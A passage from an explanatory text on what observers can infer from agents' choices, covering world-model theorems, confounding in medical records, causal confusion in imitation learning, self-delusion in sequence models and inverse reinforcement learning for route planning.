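An agent can also reveal how outcomes actually come about by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

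Treating patients doesn't fit these assumptions because death is irreversible, so consider a machine with a button that works 90% of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times and can pursue its goal in either of two ways, by aiming for at most r successes or for more than r. An agent that knows the true rate aims for more than r when r is below 90, and for at most r when r is 90 or higher, because the median number of successes is 90. The value of r at which it switches therefore reveals the rate, much as the lottery did.

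When a goal spans many button presses, a small error in an agent's beliefs can greatly reduce its chance of success. At r = 95, an agent that thought the button worked 96% of the time would still aim for more than 95 successes. It would succeed only 2.4% of the time, whereas aiming for at most 95 would succeed 97.6% of the time. The doctor had an error of the same size but lost at most six points on any single offer.

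Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover each probability p from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the button, where p = 0.9, this gives the following limits in percentage points.

| Longest sequence of sub-goals | Best possible agent (δ = 0) | Half the best success rate (δ = 0.5) | A tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
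| 101 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| 1,001 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 10,001 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

An agent that usually fails must still have an accurate model if it can maintain a tenth of the best success rate over very long sequences.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an accident has a true probability of 0.1%, the limit on the error for n = 1,001 and δ = 0.5 is 0.2 percentage points, twice that probability. An agent could therefore treat the accident as impossible and still meet the standard. Good performance on these goals doesn't rule out blind spots about rare but serious risks, which are the sort one would most want to find.

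The result does not hold for agents that are good only at goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any probability, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. A doctor who always correctly chose B over A would behave the same way whether the survival rates were 95% and 90% or 20% and 10%. The lottery solved this by giving the doctor an option with a known probability. With goals that take many steps, the agent has to judge how often something will happen.

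Real agents may be good at some goals and bad at others, so Richens and colleagues also tested cases where the theorem's conditions don't hold. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using records of what followed random actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. But a simplified version of their algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny and the agents had learned from actual outcomes, not from anyone's choices.

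*General agents contain world models* also describes a variant that recovers beliefs instead of facts. The proof still works if we assume only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, and the algorithm then returns that model. Applying the same reasoning to the doctor's switch points gives 96% and 92%. Choices reveal q in every case, so an observer needs separate evidence that the agent is competent before treating the result as an estimate of p.

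Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also continues the work, addressing decisions under uncertainty.

### Why one routine is not enough

An ordinary person who keeps making the same choice does not meet the conditions of these theorems. The doctor chooses between A and B a thousand times, but nobody offers the doctor lotteries with known odds, moves the doctor to altered wards, or sets goals that depend on exact survival rates. Even if the doctor always chose the better treatment, the record would show only which treatment was better.

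Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. If nobody near that highway had ever ordered a pizza, the drone could have a perfect record with the same faulty map. A person with a false belief can likewise have a good record because they never faced a situation where the belief mattered.

The algorithms set a goal or change the environment and observe how the agent responds. Someone who has only a fixed record of past choices can't do this and has to hope the record contains enough variety.

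Ambuehl and colleagues point out that Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to people as well as machines. But the experiments in their review suggest that few people would satisfy its conditions, since many misread even a small table of data. The theorems are more relevant to systems that learn from the results of their own actions across many tasks than to models trained to imitate such people.

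### Predicting choices in a new setting

A person might have accurate beliefs about familiar conditions without being able to adapt to every change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer with unlimited data from one environment can then predict about an agent's choices in another. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best. They also assume that it is grounded, meaning that it knows exactly what its decisions lead to in the first environment.

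In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have it at a particular level. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data perfectly but lead to opposite choices for the new patients.

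| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, patients at that level | 50% | 100% |
| Original data, other patients | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by one model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the other model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ in how the other 60% of patients would respond once the second drug changed their blood pressure, and the original data contain no information about this. The system's past behaviour would be the same whether it believed treatment 1 was 80 points better, treatment 0 was 40 points better, or anything in between.

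The observer can predict the system's choice when the old and new conditions overlap enough. If the success rates were the same but more than two-thirds of patients were already at that level, treatment 1 would be better overall even in the worst case, where everyone else would do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0, so the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1. Data from several environments also narrow the range.

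Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any choice if the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Small errors in the system's beliefs also make its choices less predictable. When the researchers allowed its believed probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the limits in the example widened from 80 and 40 points to 88 and 55.

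Some of the system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. One is its belief about whether a patient would have had a different result if they had belonged to another group, which is a common test of fairness. Any behaviour is consistent with the belief that the group makes no difference.

The same limits apply to people. A doctor can be right about every kind of patient they have treated and wrong about a kind they have never seen. Nothing in the record would show the error, even to a researcher who had confirmed all the doctor's beliefs about past patients.

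### Choices made while still learning

People can also get better at choosing with experience, and a record of their choices may include the period when they were still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer a learner's rewards from the learner's actions alone. If a doctor cares only about survival, we can treat the reward for prescribing a treatment as its survival rate, so inferring the reward also gives information about p. However, the paper assumes fixed rewards and leaves random ones, such as whether a particular patient lives, to future work.

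One of its models assumes that the learner's average regret falls towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by always recommending the learner's most recent action. For a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's total regret.

The observer learns which action is best but may learn nothing else about the rewards. For instance, if someone always takes the best action, their choices would still fit equal rewards for every action.

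A learner who follows the softmax rule reveals more, because how often they choose a worse option depends on how much worse they think it is. Suppose the doctor prescribes A to 88% of the first 1,000 patients, then learns the true survival rates and prescribes it to about 8% from then on. An observer who knows that β = 50 can count all the prescriptions and apply the softmax rule in reverse. After 10,000 patients, the observer would estimate that B is 3.4 points better, and after 100,000, 4.8 points better. The estimate approaches the true difference of 5 points because the early prescriptions become a smaller share of the total.

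Both models assume that the learner eventually reaches correct beliefs, but experience may not be enough for that. Ambuehl and colleagues report that results from short experiments on causal learning often hold up when the studies last days or weeks. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide had years of experience, but they didn't learn from their patients' results that they were wrong.

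### Practices that work without anyone understanding them

A group can arrive at a good practice even if none of its members has accurate beliefs about it. Suppose many hospitals each try treatment A on 20 patients and treatment B on 20 others, then adopt whichever saves more patients, tossing a coin if there is a tie. About 72% of the hospitals would choose B. With 200 patients on each treatment, about 97% would. Nobody has to estimate a survival rate or know how either treatment works. A model that copied the most common practice would recommend B in both cases.

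This kind of selection works only if people make different choices, can see the results and tend to copy whatever did better. If every hospital had used A from the start, there would have been nothing to compare it with.

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve in this way in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five people, with five attempts each, and each person saw the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two attempts. The wheels became faster along the chains. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, people later in the chains did no better than those earlier on.

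In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not speed up the improvement. Two physical factors affect the wheel's speed, but most theories covered only one, and people who received such a theory explored fewer alternatives. An incomplete explanation can therefore hinder a process that would otherwise find good solutions.

In *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues partly replicated the experiment and found instead that participants' understanding increased as the wheels improved. It is therefore uncertain how much people learned about the wheel. But the wheels became faster in both studies, so the settings that people passed on reflected how the wheels actually worked, whether or not anyone could explain it.

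Selection is easy with a laboratory wheel, which gives clear feedback within seconds, but harder with methods of preparing cassava. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava roots, which contain chemicals that release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for about two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots would remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, but it would leave enough poison to cause serious harm over several years.

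A cook who skipped most of these steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so someone relying on their own experience would probably drop them. Henrich argues that the practice survives because people copy it faithfully without knowing what each step does. People brought cassava to Africa without the full method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in some places.

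Nobody observed how the Tukanoan method developed, so we don't know how much came from selection and how much from someone's insight. But the method is good evidence that a practice can fit p better than the beliefs of the people who follow it do. A model trained to copy the cooks would keep the steps that remove the poison, whereas a planner that knew about immediate illness but not slow poisoning would probably recommend dropping them.

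This success doesn't contradict the theorems, because the cooks follow a single routine for one kind of root. The tradition gives a correct way to prepare bitter cassava without explaining why it is correct. Sweet varieties contain much less of the poison and need less preparation, but you couldn't tell from the cooks' routine, or from a perfect copy of it, which steps are unnecessary for them.

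## When the person knew something the record does not show

In the earlier examples, the doctor had false beliefs and the researcher had an accurate record. But doctors also notice things about their patients that nobody enters in a database, so a doctor may have had a good reason for a choice that looks like a mistake in the data.

Suppose a hospital doctor can prescribe a standard drug or a stronger one. The stronger drug improves every patient's chances, but it has unpleasant side effects, so the doctor mostly keeps it for patients who look sick. The record lists the drug and the outcome for 1,000 patients, but not how they looked.

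| | Survival on the standard drug | Survival on the stronger drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look well | 432 of 450 (96%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Patients who look sick | 35 of 50 (70%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| Everyone, as in the record | 467 of 500 (93.4%) | 409 of 500 (81.8%) |

The stronger drug saves more patients in both groups. In the record as a whole, it seems to lower survival by 11.6 percentage points, because 90% of the patients who received it already looked sick.

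A model trained to predict survival from this record learns the figures in the bottom row. They are correct when the doctor chooses the drug as usual, but they are wrong about the actual mechanism, p, which describes what happens when someone else chooses. Because half the patients look sick, giving everyone the stronger drug would save 89%, and giving everyone the standard drug would save 83%. If the hospital followed the model and stopped using the stronger drug, survival would fall from 87.6% to 83%, causing 46 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

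A researcher who trusted the recorded percentages would blame the doctor. Half the patients get each drug, so an algorithm that assumed the doctor knows the recorded rates would infer that the doctor values prescribing the stronger drug as much as 11.6 percentage points of survival. If it assumed instead that the doctor cares only about survival, it would infer that the doctor mistakenly believes the two drugs are equally good.

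The researcher might be right. The same 1,000 entries could come from a hospital where the stronger drug does kill people and a mistaken doctor prescribes it regardless of how patients look. Nothing in the record distinguishes the two hospitals, though researchers have devised tests that use other features of judges' and doctors' decisions.

### Recovering the effect of the drug

The most direct remedy is to record what the doctor saw. A researcher who knew each patient's appearance could compare similar patients and then average over the two groups:

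P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, appearance) × P(appearance), summed over the two appearances

For the stronger drug this gives 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.89, the correct figure. The method works only if no other hidden influence remains and some patients of each kind received each drug. A randomised trial avoids the first requirement because it assigns the drug by coin toss, regardless of a patient's appearance.

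Without a trial, a researcher can look for an instrumental variable, something that changes the action but affects the outcome only through the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a model trained without data on the season may learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly.

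In the hospital, the instrument could be a supply shortage. Suppose that in some weeks the doctor can give the stronger drug to only half of the patients who look sick. The share of all patients who get it falls from 50% to 30%, and survival falls from 87.6% to 85.6%. Dividing the 2-point fall in survival by the 20-point fall in use gives a benefit of 10 percentage points. That is the true effect on patients who look sick, the only ones whose treatment the shortage changed. The calculation doesn't measure the smaller benefit for the others. It also fails if the shortage is linked to survival in another way, for instance if an epidemic both caused the shortage and made patients sicker. Shao warns that real data often don't satisfy such assumptions.

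### Copying a by-product of the choice

If the recorded outcomes are misleading, a model that ignores them and copies the doctor can still fail, either because the record contains too little information or because it contains too much.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two models that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

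Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time, and a driver who is braking at one moment is still braking at the next 90% of the time. A model that always repeats the previous action will correctly predict the driver's action in 98% of the recorded moments, but if it starts driving with the brake off, it will never brake. In a hospital record, an order for a blood test that monitors the stronger drug could mislead a model in the same way.

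De Haan and colleagues produced this failure, which they call causal misidentification, by adding the previous action to the models' input in five simulated control tasks and video games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Models given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other models did but scored worse when playing the game.

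They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A model that saw where its car had recently been predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions when driving (6.49 against 3.38). Testing such a model on more recordings would not reveal the problem, because the misleading pattern holds in all of them.

Their remedy is to find out which features actually cause the expert's actions. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. One neural network learns a policy for all of them, by training with a random selection of features hidden each time and a list of which ones it can see. The researchers then choose among the policies in one of two ways:

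- They ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
- They run the policies in the environment and compare the total rewards.

Running the policies identified the correct causes in the two simplest tasks after tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked in those tasks, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert repeatedly corrects the learner. But asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert doesn't reliably lead to a high score. The method also needs a description of the situation in which causes and by-products are separate features. A hospital would be reluctant to test candidate policies on patients.

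Two later methods work without questioning the expert or using rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with models that copy the previous action. Because the researchers know in advance what to suppress, the model can learn entirely from recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) requires control over the situation in which each demonstration starts, but no causal diagram. Its tests covered two simple simulated tasks.

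Someone outside the project can check a finished model by changing one feature at a time. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) tested two agents that had to turn left or right in a maze to collect a reward. Under ordinary conditions, with the reward on the left, both turned left 99.6% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward without changing the floor. One agent still found the reward 99.6% of the time, but the other, which had learned to follow the type of floor, turned towards it only about half the time. Both agents had learned by trial and error, so this mistake isn't limited to models that imitate people.

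### Copying without the expert's information

Even a copy that ignores every by-product may lack information the expert used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film traffic from above. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind them react to.

In the simplified version, the light and the visible traffic each have two possible states. The driver should speed up if the two states match and slow down otherwise. The driver always gets this right and scores 1. On film, the driver speeds up half the time whatever the traffic looks like, so a perfect copy does the same. It is right half the time, by chance, and scores 0.5.

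Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for when copying works, which they call the π-backdoor criterion. Draw the causal diagram and delete every arrow that leaves the action, X. Then look for a set Z of variables, all available to the imitator, that blocks every remaining path between X and the result, Y. In symbols,

Y ⊥ X | Z, in the diagram without arrows out of X

Holding the middle variable fixed blocks a path through a chain or a fork. A collider blocks a path unless it is held fixed. If such a set z exists, the policy π(x|z) = P(x|z) gives the same results as the expert. If none exists, no policy computed from the record matches the expert's results under every mechanism that fits the diagram.

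In the hospital, the path is drug ← appearance → survival, and nothing in the record blocks it. When a copy of the doctor gives the stronger drug to a random half of the patients, 86% of patients survive, compared with 87.6% under the doctor. If the doctor had instead followed a superstition and chosen by something irrelevant to survival, such as the patient's accent, there would be no such path and the copy would do exactly as well as the doctor. Leaving out information the doctor used therefore harms the copy only if that information is relevant to survival.

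Using every recorded variable can also be a mistake. In another driving example from Zhang and colleagues, a car in the left lane also reacts to the hidden tail light, and to the weather, which affects how well the driver does. An imitator that watches the left car indirectly reacts to the weather, which the expert driver never did. Zhang and colleagues added up the differences in probability between each imitator's results and the expert's. The total was 0.29 for the imitator that used every variable and 0.002 for one that ignored the left car.

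When the diagram offers no guarantee, the numbers in the record may still help. The imitator needs a recorded variable, S, that carries all of the action's influence on what the expert wants, which Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate. It also needs policies whose effect on S the researcher can compute. It then picks a policy that makes S as common as it was under the expert. With two actions, 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no surrogate, the share of action 1 is

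π(1) = [P(S) − P(S|do(0))] / [P(S|do(1)) − P(S|do(0))]

If the doctor cares only about survival, survival can serve as S. An imitator that knew the true survival rates would give the stronger drug to (0.876 − 0.83) / (0.89 − 0.83) = 77% of patients, chosen at random, and save as many as the doctor does. It has to give the drug to more people than the doctor does because it can't tell who needs it most. Matching the doctor's survival rate is mainly useful when nobody has recorded what the expert wants, since someone who knew that survival was the only goal would give everyone the stronger drug.

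For decisions that take several steps, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) applies a version of the criterion to each action, starting with the last. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the current form of the criterion, and an algorithm can check whether it holds for a given diagram. Someone still has to draw the diagram, which requires knowing roughly what the record leaves out.

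A long record can sometimes reveal part of what the expert saw, because earlier events leave traces of it. Shao develops an imitation method for cases where the expert sees some hidden variables and the rest are noise that nobody sees. The policy uses the history to recover the expert's information, while the method tries to keep the noise from creating false patterns. For example, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a compass and the expert's steering, so an imitator that can't observe the wind may learn to steer by the compass.

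### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still go wrong once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, which predicts each event from the ones before it, learns from many such records that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

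That prediction is correct for the expert. But the model has no information about where the prize is, so when it has to act, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The error comes from how the model updates its estimate of a hidden fact, θ, after an action a and an observation o:

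- After someone else's action, P(θ|a,o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ,a).
- After its own action, P(θ|do(a),o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o|θ,a).

The factor P(a|θ) belongs in the first formula because an expert's action is evidence of what the expert knows. When the model chooses the action itself, it gets no new information from that choice, so it should learn only from what happens next.

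Another simulation used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its estimate that arm 3 is best from 20% to 8%. If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the estimate rises to 33%. After five straight losses on arm 3, the estimate is 89% instead of about 0.1%. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model that counted its own pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm. A model that treated its pulls as interventions mostly chose the best arm by the end of each run.

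The same thing can happen in the hospital. A model trained on the doctor's record infers from a prescription of the stronger drug that the patient looks sick, and that inference is correct 90% of the time. If the model itself assigns the drug at random, it will still predict survival of 81.8%, although the true chance is 89%.

One remedy is to build a causal model that includes the hidden fact and use the second formula. Another is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says at each step what they would have done. Both require the reasons behind the expert's actions, either in the causal model or directly from the expert. Ortega and colleagues left learning from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events would not solve it. If the model departs from one recording, another that begins with the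 action the model took may come from an expert who knew something different.

The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. For example, if they show what is in the box, the model's own choice adds no information about the contents.

### Asking for a good outcome

Some models, the best known being the Decision Transformer, learn to predict which action people took given the situation and how well things turned out. To use one, a person enters a good outcome and takes the action the model predicts. This appears to avoid copying mistakes, since the model can imitate only the successes.

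Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how it can fail. In their example, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, an average loss of 2.5. The recorded players chose the safe action, this gamble and a worse one equally often. Among the records that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 imitates these records, so it gambles a third of the time and earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 on average. These records include only the gambles that won, and more data doesn't change the proportions.

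"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that asking a model for an outcome reliably produces it only if knowing the outcome would not help predict the random events along the way. The paper's remedy, ESPER, trains a neural network to group records by what the players did, leaving out anything that reveals their luck. It then labels each record with its group's average reward, so a user can ask for a high average instead of a lucky result.

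ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling task, while the standard method averaged about zero. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time and the standard method won 57%. ESPER needs a good model of how the environment changes, and its results can vary between training runs.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the outcome someone asks for and the goal they care about. In the gamble, asking for a reward of 1 ignores how much the losers lost. When the two match, asking for success improves on the recorded behaviour, but only cautiously:

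π(a|s, success) = π(a|s) × P(success|s,a) / P(success|s)

The doctor who chose between treatments A and B gave B to 11.9% of patients. B makes up 12.5% of the prescriptions among survivors, so a model asked for survival would choose B only slightly more often than the doctor did. If the hospital adopted that model and repeatedly retrained it on the new results, it would take about 37 rounds before B was prescribed more often than A.

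Neither approach removes confounding. In the record of the two drugs, the stronger drug accounts for 50% of all prescriptions but 46.7% of those to survivors, so a model asked for survival would prescribe it less often, even though it is the better drug. Averaging within groups, as ESPER does, would not help, because the recorded survival rates of 81.8% for the stronger drug and 93.4% for the weaker one are themselves misleading.

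### Whether larger models and datasets have helped

More records of the same kind can't supply a variable that all of them lack. Ortega and colleagues say the bias in their setting remains no matter how large the model and dataset are. Paster and colleagues found that the standard method did no better on the game 2048 when they increased the data from 250,000 steps to five million.

More varied data could in principle reduce causal confusion, since by-products and causes would occur separately more often, but recent robots still show it. Vision-language-action models start from large networks already trained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to carry out spoken or written instructions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested some on packing a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table,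 and the person packed one first and the fries later. When an episode began with only one burger, the robots skipped it and went straight to the fries, as if they had already packed a burger. Because the test breaks the training pattern on purpose, it doesn't show how often robots would make this mistake in ordinary use.

*CofactVLA* (2026) describes a similar tendency to ignore instructions in favour of familiar objects and layouts. Its method compares the model's normal processing with its processing when the instruction is hidden, to find and suppress the influence of appearances alone. The developers report that this raised success by 52.3 percentage points in real-robot tests under unfamiliar conditions. Researchers usually blame a lack of variety in the data, but the model's design matters too. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that models with different designs can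 rely on shortcuts to different degrees after training on the same data.

Preference data have the same weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models learned misleading features even after training on many comparisons.

There is less direct evidence on self-delusion in recent language models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning to tell it that its second-choice action was correct. The model's preferred action switched in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. The model gives great weight to text in its own reasoning, but the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model mistakes its own guesses for evidence.

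Other researchers collect more information about each choice. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they act and trains the model to attend to the same places. This can direct the model to the cup because the cup is in the picture, but it can't recover what the camera never filmed. In the hospital example, someone would still have to write down how sick each patient looked.

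## Recommending actions from observed practice

A hospital can use its records to advise its doctors in several ways. It can recommend what most doctors do, or what the doctors with the best results do. It can infer what doctors are trying to achieve and plan for that goal using facts from another source. It can use the recorded outcomes to predict what will happen to each patient. If none of these is good enough, it can run an experiment.

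The advice is only useful if it is better than what the doctor would have done anyway. That depends on what kind of mistakes the doctor makes and whether the data contain information that could correct them.

### Copying colleagues

Advice based on common practice can correct a doctor's unusual mistakes, but not a mistake that most doctors share, such as the former belief that encainide and flecainide prevented deaths after heart attacks.

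Copying only the most successful doctors can avoid this problem if they do better because of the choices in the record, rather than because of luck or healthier patients. Suppose every doctor in a city treats 50 patients, each with a 90% chance of survival. By luck alone, about 11% of the doctors will lose no more than two patients, a survival rate of at least 96%. Copying the most successful doctors also doesn't help if every doctor prescribes the same harmful drug.

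Jason Ku Wang, Jonathan Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of copying in a 2018 study of doctors' orders for tests, drugs and other hospital care. Stanford's Scope blog describes the study as a step towards OrderRex, a tool that shows doctors what their colleagues ordered for similar patients.

The researchers used records from 2010 to 2013 at one academic hospital. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected from the patients' records. They classed 397 of them as having low patient mortality. They trained one recommender on 1,046 of these clinicians' patients and another on 5,230 patients of all kinds of clinicians.

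Wang and colleagues then scored the suggestions for six common diagnoses against two references: clinical guidelines and the care of patients who had done better than expected. A score of 1 means that every order in the reference ranked above every order outside it, and random suggestions would score 0.5.

| Source of the suggestions | Match with guidelines | Match with care of patients who did better than expected |
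|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Order lists that hospital staff wrote by hand | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

Chen concluded that a recommender should learn from all clinicians, because unusual behaviour by individual clinicians averages out. But the recommender trained on all clinicians also learned from five times as many patients as the one trained only on low-mortality clinicians, which may be the only reason it did better.

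Neither column shows whether patients would live longer if doctors followed the suggestions. Guidelines can contain the same mistakes as common practice, and patients who did better than expected may have been healthier in ways that nobody recorded. The study is decent evidence that a model that copies common practice can produce a sensible list of orders, but it couldn't have revealed an error like the one about encainide and flecainide.

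The developers also tested whether such a list helps. *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 43 physicians entered orders for simulated patients. When suggestions were available, the physicians used them in 98% of cases, and about 95% agreed that the system would be useful. An earlier version of the paper, *Usability of a Machine-Learning Clinical Order Recommender System Interface* (2020), reports that physicians placed slightly more orders with the recommender (17.3 against 15.7), but the appropriateness score hardly changed (difference −0.1, confidence interval −0.4 to 0.2). That makes sense if the physicians already knew what their colleagues usually do. A trainee or a doctor working outside their specialty might gain more.

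### Planning from drivers' goals

Inferring people's goal from their choices can lead to better advice than copying those choices, if two conditions hold. The planner needs accurate information from a source other than those choices, and the inferred goal must not be distorted by people's false beliefs. The two-treatment example met only the first condition, so the planner recommended the worse treatment.

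*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applies this approach to the world's roads. The model has about 200 million states, most of them stretches of road, and gives each stretch a penalty based on features such as distance, surface, speed limit and predicted travel time. Training on 110 million trips adjusts the penalties until the routes with the lowest total penalty resemble the ones people took. A navigation app can then find the route with the lowest total penalty between any two places.

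Rawat and Rust report a 16 to 24% relative improvement in the share of recommended routes that exactly match the route the driver took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24%.

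The model therefore predicts drivers' choices better, but this doesn't show that anyone had a better journey. Suppose a bridge takes 10 minutes to cross and the detour takes 15, but 70% of drivers take the detour because they wrongly think the bridge is jammed. Recommending the detour matches 70% of trips and recommending the bridge matches 30%, so a system that corrected the drivers' mistake would score lower.

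Whether the model learns such a mistake depends on how the costs can vary. In the nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. A formula using only general road features raised this to 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustment for every stretch of road, 360 million parameters in all, raised it to 50.3%. Most of the gain came from the part of the model that can most easily encode a false belief about a single bridge.

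The same adjustments can also correct mistakes in the map, because drivers' choices reflect what they know about the roads. In Nottingham, the map listed one road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road, and training gave it a large bonus that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map wrongly listed a stretch with flexible posts as drivable, and training gave it a large penalty.

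We can't tell from the trips alone whether a large adjustment reflects local knowledge, a real preference or a shared false belief. But somebody could list the largest adjustments in each region, as Barnes and colleagues did to find their examples, and check those roads by driving them or measuring travel times. If people avoid a road on the list that turns out to be fast and pleasant, they probably share a false belief about it.

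The trips may also partly reflect the app's earlier advice, because the people who took them were using it for directions and some probably followed its suggestions. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length, but they still expect the model to have learned some preferences that travellers don't have.

### Why roads suit the method better than medicine

A map contains most of the actual mechanism linking a driver's choices to their outcomes, because a driver who turns onto a street ends up on that street. The rest is mainly travel time, which traffic data can supply. If even a minority of drivers cross a bridge, their trips show how long the crossing takes, whatever other drivers believe. Maps and traffic data don't show how people weigh time against hills, scenery or a difficult junction, but a route planner can infer this from the routes they choose.

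In medicine, the unknown part is usually the mechanism. We already know that doctors want their patients to live. It is harder to know which drug will keep them alive, and inferring the doctors' goal from their prescriptions doesn't answer that question.

The inference is also easier for driving than for medical treatment. The average car trip in the data crosses about 100 stretches of road and takes 13 minutes, so each driver makes many small choices and soon sees how long the journey took. A driver who gets bad advice usually loses a few minutes. A patient may have only one chance at treatment and may wait months for the result.

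The method could still be useful for some medical decisions. If trials have already established how much longer a drug lets people live and how often it makes them ill, researchers could use patients' choices to help infer how patients weigh longer life against illness. The researchers would have to make sure the patients understood the trial results when they chose.

### Learning from outcomes in bail decisions

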